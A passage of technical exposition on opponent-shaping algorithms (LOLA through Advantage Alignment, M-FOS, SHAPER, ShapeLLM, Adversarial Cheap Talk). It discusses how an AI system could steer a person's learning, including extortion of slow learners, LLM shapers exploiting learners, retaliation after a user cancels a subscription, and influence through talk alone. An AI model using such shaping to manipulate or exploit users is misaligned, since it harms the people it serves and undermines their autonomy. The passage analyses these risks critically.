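One explanation for the arrogance is that LOLA agents mispredict each other. Each expects the other to make a naive update, but the other's real update also includes a shaping term. Second-order LOLA correctly predicts an ordinary LOLA agent but is wrong about another second-order one. Adding further levels may not help either. For the tandem with $\eta = 1$, *COLA* calculates that at the equilibrium a naive rider would change force by 0, a LOLA rider by 4, and riders of the next two orders by 12 and 28.

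COLA, short for consistent LOLA, looks for two update rules that are each right about the other. If $g_a$ and $g_h$ are the steps that the two players take from their current parameters, the rules must satisfy

$$g_a = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_a} V_a(\theta_a,\ \theta_h + g_h), \qquad g_h = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_h} V_h(\theta_a + g_a,\ \theta_h).$$

Each step depends on the other, so neither can be computed first. COLA represents both rules as neural networks, samples many pairs of policies, and trains the networks to minimize the difference between the two sides of each equation. The trained networks then supply the updates when the agents play the game.

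This makes learning more robust to large assumed step sizes. In the tandem game, COLA still converged at step sizes where LOLA and SOS diverged, but it did not bring the riders back to a total of 1. With $\eta = 1$, for example, one consistent rule is for each rider to change force by $(2-s)/2$. Two riders who follow it reach a total of 2 in one step, where they average −2. They are worse off than two naive learners, even though each predicted the other's step perfectly. The *COLA* paper concludes that inconsistency did not cause the arrogance.

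The equations can also have several solutions. In the tandem with $\eta = 1$, each rider changes force by $-2(s+1)$ under a different consistent rule. Two players who follow different consistent rules could therefore misjudge each other. In practice, separate training runs of COLA tended to find similar rules.

COLA's most encouraging result comes from the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to split $10 either evenly or 8–2 in its own favour. The responder always accepts an even split and learns how often to accept the unfair one. If it refuses, both get nothing. A naive responder learns to accept, because $2 is better than nothing. But the proposer earns more from fair offers if the responder accepts unfair ones less than five times in eight, so a responder that anticipates the proposer's learning has a reason to refuse. COLA was the only method tested that consistently reached the fair split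 when the assumed step size was large, though every method ended at the unfair split when it was small.

Hutter explains why SOS fails here. A LOLA responder with enough look-ahead will sometimes become less willing to accept, in order to teach the proposer to be fair. An SOS responder never will, because it has a single parameter and its naive and forecast terms always move it towards accepting. The SOS rule that stops two riders from pushing too hard also prevents the shaping term from reversing that direction.

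In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. With large assumed step sizes, COLA agents swerved, while SOS agents and LOLA agents using the straight-line approximation crashed. LOLA agents without the approximation also swerved, so inconsistency alone can't explain why LOLA agents crashed. Hutter studied a version in which the players could also predict each other's moves, and found that two shapers could still crash because each was trying to make the other give way.

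The evidence is weaker for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. With a large step size, COLA agents learned a noisy strategy similar to tit-for-tat and came close to the best joint return, but their networks satisfied the consistency equations far less well than in the tandem game. With a step size of 0.03, LOLA's updates were closer to consistent than COLA's, with an error of about 0.002 compared with 0.16. It is therefore hard to tell how much consistency contributed to COLA's success in this game.

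A person may notice that an AI is steering her and steer back, as some participants did in Cen and colleagues' experiment when they ignored songs they liked so that a recommender wouldn't repeat them. A shaper that models such a person as naive would treat the skipped songs as dislikes. At the other extreme, COLA would model her as someone who knows the AI's parameters and return, differentiates through the AI's next update, and assumes the same step size as the AI does. Neither model describes a real user who steers by rules of thumb, because she is somewhere in between.

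The games also give each player a lot of influence, because each is the other's whole environment. A responder who refuses unfair offers changes everything the proposer learns, but a single user who holds out against a system trained on millions of people changes very little. Users who want better terms would probably have to hold out together.

### Depending on how a policy is written down

A gradient step depends on the units of the parameters. In the bonus example, the person learns how often to visit, $y$, and a LOLA shaper that assumes a learning rate of 0.1 settles on a bonus of 0.1. Suppose the designer keeps that learning rate but describes the same person by the number of pairs of visits, $z = y/2$. Raising $z$ by one is worth twice as much to the AI as raising $y$ by one, and the bonus has twice the effect on the gradient for $z$. The shaping term is therefore four times as large,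 and the bonus settles at 0.4 even though the person and the payoffs haven't changed.

With one parameter, the designer could fix this by choosing a different learning rate. With several, a new description can stretch some directions and shrink others, so no single rate will compensate. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, showed that this can change what LOLA learns as well as how fast it learns. They rewrote the five-number policies of the iterated prisoner's dilemma so that one number affected all five situations. Raising it made an agent more willing to cooperate after the other had exploited it, and less willing in the other four situations. The agents could still express every policy they could before, including tit-for-tat, but LOLA, which had reliably found tit-for-tat with the original numbers, never found it with the new ones.

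Their repair, POLA, measures the size of a step by how much behaviour changes. The shaper chooses the new policy that gives the best return after the learner's response, minus a penalty for moving away from its current behaviour:

$$\theta_a' = \arg\max_{\theta}\Big[V_a\big(\theta,\ \theta_h'(\theta)\big) - \beta_{\text{out}}\,D(\pi_{\theta_a} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta})\Big].$$

It predicts that the learner will respond in the same way:

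$$\theta_h'(\theta) = \arg\max_{\phi}\Big[V_h(\theta, \phi) - \beta_{\text{in}}\,D(\pi_{\theta_h} \,\|\, \pi_{\phi})\Big].$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two policies' action probabilities, and the two $\beta$s set how heavily each player is penalised for changing its policy. Optimisation theorists call this kind of step proximal because the penalty keeps the answer close to the starting point. Returns and penalties depend only on what the players do, so if each maximisation has a single best answer, two sets of parameters that describe the same policies lead to the same new behaviour. Replacing $D$ with the squared distance between parameters, and both returns with linear approximations, gives LOLA.

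The exact update is usually too hard to compute, so Zhao and colleagues tested approximations. In outer POLA, the shaper's own step is proximal, but the predicted learner still takes one ordinary gradient step. The prediction therefore still depends on how the designer describes the learner. Even so, outer POLA found tit-for-tat with both tables of probabilities and neural networks, and it kept most of its success with the rewritten policies that defeated LOLA. (A run counted as tit-for-tat if the agents earned over 80% of the best joint reward and cooperated less than 65% of the time after a defection, thresholds that the paper admits are somewhat arbitrary.)

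POLA-DiCE estimates its updates from simulated games and approximates both players' proximal steps. Zhao and colleagues gave it recurrent neural networks that could use the whole history of play. Over ten random seeds, POLA-DiCE agents almost always cooperated with each other in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, while LOLA-DiCE agents often learned to defect every time. POLA-DiCE agents also defected against a program that always defects, so they had learned to cooperate only with opponents that cooperated back. In the Coin Game, the coins they collected were more often their own colour than those collected by LOLA-DiCE agents.

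These results mostly held when the agents could see only each other's actions and had to fit a model of the other's policy. Behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma was much the same as with direct access to the policy, and cooperation in the Coin Game fell slightly. This improves on the 2017 version of LOLA, which lost most of its effect in a similar test, though the two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. However, each update requires a large number of simulated games.

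Parametrisation matters most when the learner is a person, because a person has no agreed set of parameters. A designer could describe her by the probability of each choice, by the log-odds of those choices, or by the weights of a network fitted to her clicks. All three descriptions might predict her current behaviour equally well but, with the same learning rate, give different predictions of what she will learn next. LOLA provides no basis for choosing between them.

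POLA at least turns this into a question about behaviour, which an experimenter can observe. The designer would need to know how readily the person changes what she does, and in which situations. But POLA also assumes that learners who behave alike now will respond alike to the same experience, which may be false for people. Two pupils can give the same correct answers even though one understands the method and the other has memorised the examples. The next lesson will then change their answers in different ways. A model based on behaviour alone would need enough varied questions to tell the two pupils apart.

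### The learner's gradient

None of the work described here combines the three repairs. Zhao and colleagues note that SOS and COLA still depend on parametrisation and that POLA is not consistent. All three also still need the learner's gradient, as LOLA does. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, point out that all three require the learner's payoffs, learning rule and parameters, although one version of POLA can replace the parameters with a model of the policy fitted to the learner's actions.

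A designer might estimate a person's policy from records of her choices, but her payoffs are harder to infer. Suppose the designers of the bonus app assume that bonuses attract her, but they make her feel bought, so she visits less. The mixed derivative in the shaping term then has the wrong sign, so a LOLA shaper raises the bonus when it should lower it. SOS, COLA and POLA all take the learner's return as given, so none of them would correct the mistake.

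## Shaping a learner whose parameters cannot be seen

A shaper doesn't need a formula for the learner's next update if it can find out by trial and error what raises its return once the learner has adapted. Take the bonus app again, with a user who feels bought. Suppose she settles at one visit a day without a bonus and half a visit a day with a bonus of 0.5. The AI's return, $y - x^2/2$, is then 1 without the bonus and 0.375 with it. A designer who ran both versions, waited for users to adjust and compared the returns would drop the bonus. This is model-free shaping, in which the shaper has no model of how the learner updates and sees only the results.

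### Treating each episode as a round

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a general algorithm called M-FOS. It involves an ordinary game, such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma, nested inside an outer game. One complete play of the inner game is an episode, and the learner updates after every episode. Each episode is a single round of the outer game, which Lu and colleagues call the meta-game.

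| | Inner game | Outer game |
|---|---|---|
| **State** | The moves in the last round | Both players' policies in the last episode |
| **Action** | Cooperate or defect | The shaper's policy for the next episode |
| **Reward** | The payoff for the round | The shaper's return for the whole episode |
| **What happens next** | Another round | The learner updates and a new episode begins |

Training starts with a new learner whose policy is random. The two play an episode, the learner updates by whatever rule it has, and the shaper's outer policy chooses the inner policy for the next episode. In the small games this goes on for 100 episodes. The software then adds up the shaper's returns,

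$$J = \sum_{t} V_a(\theta_a^t, \theta_h^t),$$

adjusts the outer policy to raise this total, and starts again with another new learner. For the adjustment, Lu and colleagues tried two standard tools. One was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far the policy moves at each step. The other was a genetic algorithm, which makes many randomly altered copies of a policy and keeps the best.

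Neither tool differentiates through the learner's update. To the outer policy, the learner is part of an environment that responds to what the shaper does. The shaper still learns to shape because it maximises total return across the learner's updates, and a policy that teaches the learner something useful in episode 5 earns more in episodes 6 to 100. Balaguer and colleagues' method, described earlier, works on the same principle but keeps the shaper's policy fixed while the learner learns, whereas M-FOS can change its policy after every episode.

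A shaper described as "model-free" may still have access to the learner's parameters. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the outer state, one made of the players' parameters and one made of records of past play. In the prisoner's dilemma and the other small games, M-FOS used the parameters. It had no model of how the learner would update, but before each episode it received all five of the learner's probabilities from the previous episode. It had to work from past play alone only in the Coin Game.

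### A learner who would do better not to learn

Against a naive learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 a round and the learner averaged −2.14. In the same tests, LOLA averaged −1.30 and its naive partner −1.52. A player who always defects gets at least −2 a round whatever the other player does, so the learner facing M-FOS would have done better if it had defected from the start and never learned.

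An extortioner with a fixed policy has to leave a fully adapted learner at least as well off as defecting would, but M-FOS avoided this limit by switching policies. In the run that Lu and colleagues plotted, it played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating often, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. When the shaper defects, the learner's gradient also points towards defection, but the learner needs several updates to get there. Before it does, the shaper returns to extortion, which makes cooperation more rewarding than defection again.

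The learner loses so much because it adapts slowly. To check this, Lu and colleagues built a learner that sees the shaper's next policy and takes a thousand gradient steps before playing, so that it always starts close to its best response. M-FOS still came out ahead, scoring −0.71, but with a policy close to the extortion strategies of Press and Dyson. A quick learner gets a poor payoff, but it can't be led into cooperating with a shaper that has already stopped cooperating.

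M-FOS also exploited LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. With PPO, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, which is almost full cooperation. Lu and colleagues' main results give the better of the two optimisers for each pairing. Two M-FOS agents trained together averaged −1.01 and played something close to tit-for-tat. For this, Lu and colleagues had to start training against naive learners and gradually replace them with other M-FOS agents, since two model-free shapers that train together from the start may end up with almost any outcome.

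The outcome can also depend on who commits first. In a version of chicken where each driver lost 100 points in a crash, LOLA beat M-FOS by 0.87 to −0.94. LOLA tends to drive straight after its first update, and M-FOS, which began with a random policy, could only give way. When M-FOS could also choose its opening policy, it won by 0.5 to −1.5. An AI system that is already in place when a new user arrives has the same kind of advantage as a driver who commits first, at least if the user doesn't know what others have learned about the system.

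### Memory within an episode and across episodes

To play tit-for-tat, an agent has to remember what the other player just did. An agent trying to steer someone's learning also benefits from remembering earlier episodes, because the differences between them show how the learner is changing. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) calls memory of the current episode "history" and memory of earlier episodes "context".

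In the Coin Game, M-FOS needs two neural networks. One condenses the last episode into a list of numbers, and the other plays the next episode with that list as an extra input. Khan and colleagues replaced the pair with a single recurrent network, in a method they call SHAPER. A recurrent network carries an internal state from each step to the next. In SHAPER, this state also carries over between episodes and is reset only when a new learner arrives. The network's parameters stay fixed while it interacts with a given learner, so any information about that learner has to be stored in the internal state. Khan and colleagues trained the network with evolution strategies, a method that makes small random changes to the parameters and moves them towards the changes that raised the total return.

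SHAPER has no access to the learner's parameters, gradients or rewards. It was the harshest shaper tested in the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives average returns per round against new naive learners.

| First player | First player's return | Naive learner's return |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | −0.1 | −2.8 |
| M-FOS | −0.6 | −2.3 |
| Balaguer and colleagues' shaper (no memory across episodes) | −1.0 | −1.3 |
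| Another naive learner | −2.0 | −2.0 |

SHAPER scored close to 0, the highest possible score in this game. In matching pennies it won 0.9 a round, while the shaper without memory won nothing. A shaper with memory can play mostly heads or mostly tails, wait for the learner to respond, and then switch, which a fixed policy can't do.

Khan and colleagues separated the two kinds of memory by letting the learner update for two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma and then freezing it. SHAPER switched to exploiting the frozen policy and averaged −0.8, against −2.0 for the learner. When they wiped SHAPER's internal state after every episode, it averaged −1.25 and the learner −1.75. Memory of earlier episodes had let SHAPER respond to the learner no longer changing. In matching pennies, SHAPER needed this memory when an episode lasted two rounds but not when it lasted 100, because a single episode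 of that length contained enough evidence about the learner.

The learner fared better under shaping in a larger game. Two players walk around a grid, of which each sees only a part, and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When they meet, the coins they hold set their chances of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. Two naive learners scored 5.56 each per episode. When SHAPER replaced one of them, it scored 22.44 and the remaining learner scored 21.49. In the early episodes SHAPER picked up almost all the coins, especially the defect coins, so the learner was left with cooperate coins, did well with them and kept collecting them. SHAPER changed what the learner learned by limiting what the learner could try, and a company that decides what appears on a person's screen could influence that person in much the same way.

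Khan and colleagues also give a reason to distrust results from the Coin Game, including M-FOS's. A trained shaper can grab every coin before a new learner reaches any. The learner then gets no reward to learn from, and the shaper scores highly without having taught it anything. Khan and colleagues recommend checking that a learner can still learn when it plays against a competent agent that isn't a shaper. The Coin Game is also a weak test of memory, because the positions of the players and coins often reveal what just happened. Balaguer and colleagues' shaper did about as well there as SHAPER.

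### Changing what the learner's choices are worth

A different way to avoid predicting updates is to assume that the learner, however it learns, tends to choose what pays. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, describe the learner by its action values. The action value $Q_h(s, b)$ is the return that the learner can expect if it takes action $b$ in situation $s$ and both players then carry on as usual. LOQA assumes that the learner picks actions with probabilities

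$$\pi_h(b \mid s) \approx \frac{\exp Q_h(s,b)}{\sum_{b'} \exp Q_h(s,b')}.$$

With two actions of equal value, the learner chooses each half the time. If one is worth one point more than the other, the learner chooses it 73% of the time.

The value of a learner's action depends partly on how the shaper will respond to it. If the shaper starts to defect after each of the learner's defections, defecting becomes worth less to the learner, who then defects less. The shaper can estimate this effect from games it has already played, without simulating the learner's next update. LOQA agents, which use this method, learned something close to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. In the Coin Game they needed two hours, compared with eight for POLA, and cooperated with each other almost as well as agents that always cooperate.

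Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced LOQA to a single formula. It uses advantages. A player's advantage in a round, $A$, is how much better the moves just made are for that player than what it could have expected in that situation. Under LOQA's assumption about the learner, the shaping part of the gradient is roughly

$$\beta \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_a(t)\, \nabla_{\theta_a} Q_h(s_t, b_t)\Big],$$

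where $\beta$ measures how strongly the learner's choices respond to their value. In words, whenever the learner did something that went well for the shaper, the shaper should make that action worth more to the learner. It can do so only through its own later moves. So each later move that benefits the learner gets some credit for the good things the learner did earlier. Collecting all the credit that belongs to the move in round $t$ gives a modified advantage:

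$$A^*_t = A_a(t) + \beta\gamma \Big(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_a(k)\Big) A_h(t).$$

The shaper then trains with an ordinary policy gradient, with $A^*$ in place of its own advantage. The term $A_a(t)$ is what a naive learner would use. The sum in brackets is a running score of how well the shaper has done so far, with older rounds counting for less. The last factor, $A_h(t)$, measures how good the present moves are for the learner. The product favours moves that help the learner when the running score is positive and moves that hurt the learner when it is negative.

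Consider two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\beta = 1$ and made-up advantages. If the learner cooperates in the first round, the shaper's advantage there is 1; if the learner defects, it is −1. In the second round, cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the shaper and 2 for the learner, and defecting has the opposite signs. When both cooperate, the running score is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and

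$$A^* = -0.5 + 1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 2 = 1.12.$$

| Learner's move in round 1 | Shaper's move in round 2 | Shaper's own advantage | Modified advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | −0.5 | 1.12 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0.5 | −1.12 |
| Defects | Cooperates | −0.5 | −2.12 |
| Defects | Defects | 0.5 | 2.12 |

Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely. Going by its own advantage alone, the shaper would learn to defect in both cases. With the modified advantage it learns to copy what the learner did, which is tit-for-tat. (In their own code, Duque and colleagues replaced the discounted running score with a plain sum divided by the number of rounds played, because it worked better.)

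The derivation explicitly assumes that the learner learns to maximise its own return and picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times their value. It also leaves out the denominator in LOQA's formula. The shaper has to know the learner's rewards, because it trains a separate network on them to estimate $A_h$. In a bargaining game where each side normally knows only its own valuations, Duque and colleagues made all valuations public because their method would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over the PPO agents.

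They prove that, under a restrictive condition on how the learner's parameters work, LOLA's shaping term is also a sum of products of the two players' advantages. But Advantage Alignment avoids the "arrogance" that Letcher and colleagues found in LOLA. In a Nash equilibrium, no action in use is better than expected, so the extra term is zero and doesn't push the shaper away from the equilibrium.

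The method also works in much larger games. In one, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if some are left nearby. The best of ten Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0, and the best competing method scored 0.94. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for several learners, in which the shaper multiplies the running score by each learner's current advantage and adds up the results. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the method to train language models, aiming for strategies that cooperate but are hard to exploit.

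The negative running score is the part of the formula that matters most for a person, because an AI system trained this way would learn to do things that are bad for a user after she did something that reduced its reward, such as cancelling a subscription. No one would have to program this retaliation, since the same product of advantages produces both generosity and punishment.

### Language models as shapers and learners

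These methods are hard to apply to language models in practice. Second derivatives take a great deal of computation to estimate for a large network, and SHAPER relies on a recurrent internal state, which the transformers behind most language models lack. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, solved this by putting the memory into the prompt. In their method, ShapeLLM, the shaper's prompt includes what both players did in the last round and how often each outcome has occurred so far (for example, three mutual defections). The learner's prompt contains only the rules and the last round.

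Both players were copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and each move was a single token, the unit of text the model produces. A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The learner updated after each episode using PPO, while the shaper updated only at the end of the trial, to raise its return over all five episodes. After training, each pair played 100 games, and the table gives the average payoffs per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

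| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner with shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the learner ended up cooperating almost every time with a shaper that almost never did, though defecting would have given it a reward of at least 1 per round. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. The learner may have kept cooperating because it rarely defected and so had few chances to learn what reward defecting would bring. A person in the same position might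 defect out of curiosity or annoyance.

In chicken, two naive learners always settled on one driver swerving and the other going straight. Either could win, which the average payoff of 2 does not show. The shaper ensured that it won by consistently going straight early in training.

The stag hunt has no such conflict. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, but a hunter who does so alone gets nothing, and hunting hare is safer. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hare. Pairs with a shaper consistently learned to hunt stag, and the learner gained exactly as much as the shaper.

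Whether the learner gained depended on the shaper's reward. In the last row of the table, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which was enough to turn exploitation into cooperation. They also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. A shaper with that reward does best to cooperate whatever the learner does, so the learner's best reply is to defect. A designer therefore can't get a fair outcome just by adding the user's return to the system's reward.

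Garcia Segura and colleagues found that shapers did about equally well against learners that began by cooperating 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. When they showed the payoffs as a table in the prompt, the shaper's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50 and the learner's rose to 0.53, so the shaper still exploited the learner heavily. They also tested whether the shaper won only because it had more information, by giving one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode. The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken the better-informed player scored 2.60 against 1.38, but this advantage came from how the two models happened to play at the start. When the other player's moves were labelled differently, the better-informed player lost every time.

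However, this ablation doesn't separate the effect of the shaper's longer memory from that of its longer objective. The naive learner's counts went back to zero after each episode, while the shaper's lasted the whole trial, and only the shaper trained on its return over five episodes. The scores also come from games against the same learner that the shaper had trained with. SHAPER was tested on new learners, which is closer to how a system meets new users every day.

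The paper notes that its experiments are limited to one small model, single-token moves with no conversation, and games with two moves and clear payoffs. It leaves open whether larger models are better shapers or harder to shape. Conversation might strengthen the effect, since the shaper could make promises or threats before it moves, but the learner could also ask what the shaper is trying to do.

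### Messages that change neither rewards nor the environment

All the shapers so far affect the learner's payoffs, but most AI systems that deal with people mainly talk to them. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022), Lu, Willi, Letcher and Foerster asked whether talk alone can shape a learner. Their shaper can only add a message to what the learner observes. It can't alter the learner's rewards, change how the environment responds to actions, or hide anything from the learner. The messages carry no information the learner needs, so an ideal learner would ignore them.

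The learners in the experiments were neural networks, and they did not ignore the shaper's messages. A network uses the same weights for everything it observes, so even an irrelevant message can change how each experience alters its behaviour. The shaper, trained over many learners' lifetimes, could make a learner do worse or better during its own training. It could also get learners to react to certain messages in ways it could use later.

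Unlike these networks, people understand messages and can decide to disregard them. People also often rely on others to tell them which experiences are worth learning from. The experiments therefore don't measure how strongly an AI system could affect human learning through talk alone. But they do rule out the argument that a system is safe because, without control over a user's rewards or options, it can't influence what she learns.

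### What a shaper would have to observe about a person

The methods differ greatly in the information they require about the learner, and much of it is unavailable when the learner is a person.

| Method | What it needs from the learner | Could a designer get it for a person? |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, SOS, COLA | Parameters, gradient and rewards | No. All three would have to come from a model of her. |
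| POLA | Gradient and rewards, plus either parameters or enough actions to fit a policy | Actions, yes. The rest would be guesses. |
| M-FOS in small games | Parameters | No. |
| LOQA, Advantage Alignment | Rewards and actions | Actions, yes. Rewards only through stand-ins such as ratings or purchases. |
| M-FOS in the Coin Game, SHAPER, ShapeLLM | Actions only | Yes, but not the repeated fresh starts that training needs. |
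| Adversarial Cheap Talk | A score for how the learner turns out | Often, with the same problem of fresh starts. |

Methods that need only a learner's actions could most easily carry over to people, because companies already record what users do. But these methods require many learners. In the small games, each round of training for the PPO version of M-FOS used 4,096 parallel runs, each covering 100 of a learner's updates. A tutor can't return a pupil to the start of the year to test a different first lesson. A designer with few users would have to train the shaper on simulated people, so it would learn to steer the simulation.

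A platform with millions of users has another option, since each new user is roughly a fresh start. It could give different versions of its system to different groups, keep each group on its version for a year, and then adopt the version that earned most. This is a slow, manual form of M-FOS's outer loop, and people could run it without having heard of opponent shaping. Nobody could tell from the year's earnings alone whether the winning version earned more because it served people better or because it taught them habits that were profitable for the company.

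## Choosing a model of how a person learns

A designer who can't experiment on millions of users has to train the shaper on simulated people, and must first decide how those people learn. One option is the naive learner from the earlier sections, who follows the gradient of her own return. Others are Q-learners, no-regret learners, Bayesian learners and recurrent networks fitted to records of human choices.

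### One experience, five learners

Suppose a woman decides each evening whether to open an app or read a book. Reading is always worth 0.5 to her. Opening the app is worth 1 for ten evenings, until the company fills it with advertisements, and from then on it is worth 0. How long she keeps opening it depends on how she learns. (The numbers are made up.)

A Q-learner keeps an estimate $Q$ of what each option is worth. After each choice, she moves that option's estimate part of the way towards the reward $r$ she received:

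$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

In tasks with several steps, the target also includes the discounted value of the situation she reaches. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far her estimate moves toward the target each time. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and a starting estimate of 0.5, her estimate of the app's value reaches 0.99 after the good evenings, then drops to 0.69 after one bad evening and 0.48 after two. Reading now looks better to her, so she stops using the app.

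A gradient learner adjusts the probability $p$ of opening the app. If her parameter is the log-odds of opening it, each evening's update is $\eta\,p(1-p)$ times the app's worth minus the book's. With $\eta = 1$ and an even chance at the start, $p$ reaches 76% after the good evenings, and it takes eleven bad ones to bring it below a half. A higher $\eta$ wouldn't reduce that number, because the good evenings would also have raised $p$ further.

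Many no-regret learners add up what each option would have earned so far and mostly choose the one with the highest total. After the good evenings, the app's total is 10 and the book's is 5, and the book's total catches up only after ten bad evenings. The longer the app has been good, the longer such a learner keeps using it after it turns bad.

A Bayesian learner has beliefs about how likely a visit is to be good, and updates them by the rules of probability. If she starts out thinking every likelihood is equally plausible and assumes the true one never changes, her estimate after ten good visits and $k$ bad ones is $11/(12+k)$, which falls to a half after ten bad visits. If she had allowed for the company changing the app, a few bad visits might have been enough to lower her estimate that far. How fast she learns therefore depends on her starting beliefs, including beliefs about how often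 things change.

A recurrent network could behave in any of these ways. The modeller trains it to predict people's next choices from their earlier choices and rewards, then freezes its weights. From then on, an "update" is a change in the network's internal state when a new choice and reward come in. The data determine the speed of these updates, so the modeller doesn't set it.

A shaper would learn that it could spoil one evening at a time if it were trained on the Q-learner, and ten in a row if it were trained on the gradient learner.

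### Fitting the models to people

| Learner | What the modeller needs | Where people are likely to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Records of choices, plus assumptions about her return and her parameters | She can change her mind in one step, and may not know which small change would help |
| Q-learner | Her choices and the reward after each one | One number per option is a poor memory, and she may explore out of curiosity, not at random |
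| No-regret | An assumed guarantee; checking it requires the payoffs of options she didn't take | The guarantee needs many rounds, and she may never learn what she missed |
| Bayesian | Choices or stated beliefs, plus assumed starting beliefs | She forgets and overlooks evidence |
| Recurrent network | Long records of choices and rewards, usually from many people | It can copy human memory and exploration, but only in situations like those in the records |

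In their basic forms, none of these learning models includes a person's beliefs about why the app got worse. A person who decides that the company is taking advantage of her might delete the app after one bad evening and ignore any later improvement. A Bayesian model can include beliefs about the company's motives, but the modeller has to add them.

A short record of ten choices provides little information about one person's learning rate, so modellers often pool data from many people. If half of them learn very fast and half very slowly, a single fitted rate may describe none of them, and a shaper trained on a model with that rate could mispredict how each of them learns.

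### Regret and what a shaper can gain

A modeller who doesn't know which rule a person follows might assume only that she does reasonably well in the long run. Regret makes this precise. Over $T$ rounds in which the shaper plays $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and the learner plays $b_1, \dots, b_T$, her regret is

$$\max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_h(a_t, b) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_h(a_t, b_t),$$

where $u_h$ is her payoff. It measures how much more she could have earned with the best single action, played throughout. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the shaper does.

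This is a modest standard. If the woman opens the app on all ten good evenings and all ten bad ones, she earns 10. Reading every evening would also have earned 10, so her regret is zero, even though she could have earned 15 by switching at the right moment. The naive learner that M-FOS exploited didn't meet even this standard, since its regret measured against always defecting was at least 0.14 a round. The theoretical guarantee applies in the long run, so it doesn't protect a slow learner in a short relationship.

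*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that a shaper that knows a no-regret learner's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to the leader's optimum, provided that none of her actions is redundant. The shaper commits to the optimal mix of actions, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly her best. Every other response then gives her a payoff that is lower by at least a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose those responses only in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

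Whether the shaper can do better than the leader's optimum depends on the learning rule. Deng and colleagues show that it can against "mean-based" learners, who nearly always choose an action that would have earned the highest total payoff so far, or close to it. Several popular algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which gives more probability to actions that have done better in the past. The following game is theirs, except that 0.1 replaces a number that shrinks towards zero. The shaper chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

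| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

As leader, the shaper can get a payoff of at most 0 here. It gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but the learner prefers Middle if the shaper plays Bottom more than half the time.

Suppose the shaper plays Top for 100 rounds and then Bottom for 100, against a learner who always picks the action with the highest running total, with ties going the shaper's way. In the first half, Left's total rises to 10, Middle's falls to −100 and Right's stays at 0, so she plays Left. In the second half, Left loses its lead after ten rounds and she moves to Right, which gives the shaper 2 a round for the remaining 90. Middle would now give her 1 a round, but its total takes all 100 rounds to get back to 0, so she never switches to it. The shaper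 averages 0.9 a round over the 200 rounds. A person who tried a feature when it was broken, and still avoids it long after the company fixed it, makes the same mistake.

The learner ends with a total of 0, and no single action played in every round would have earned her more, so she has no regret. But in the 90 rounds when she played Right, Middle would have earned her 90 points. Swap regret includes such losses because it allows a different replacement for each action she used. Deng and colleagues prove that against a learner whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the shaper can't beat the leader's optimum in the long run.

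The same limit holds when the learner has only two actions, because a no-regret learner then has no swap regret either. In the app example, ten good evenings followed by ten bad ones spoil half of the woman's evenings. The company could spoil about as many by mixing good and bad evenings at random from the start, so the schedule gains it nothing over time. The leader's optimum is also the limit in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

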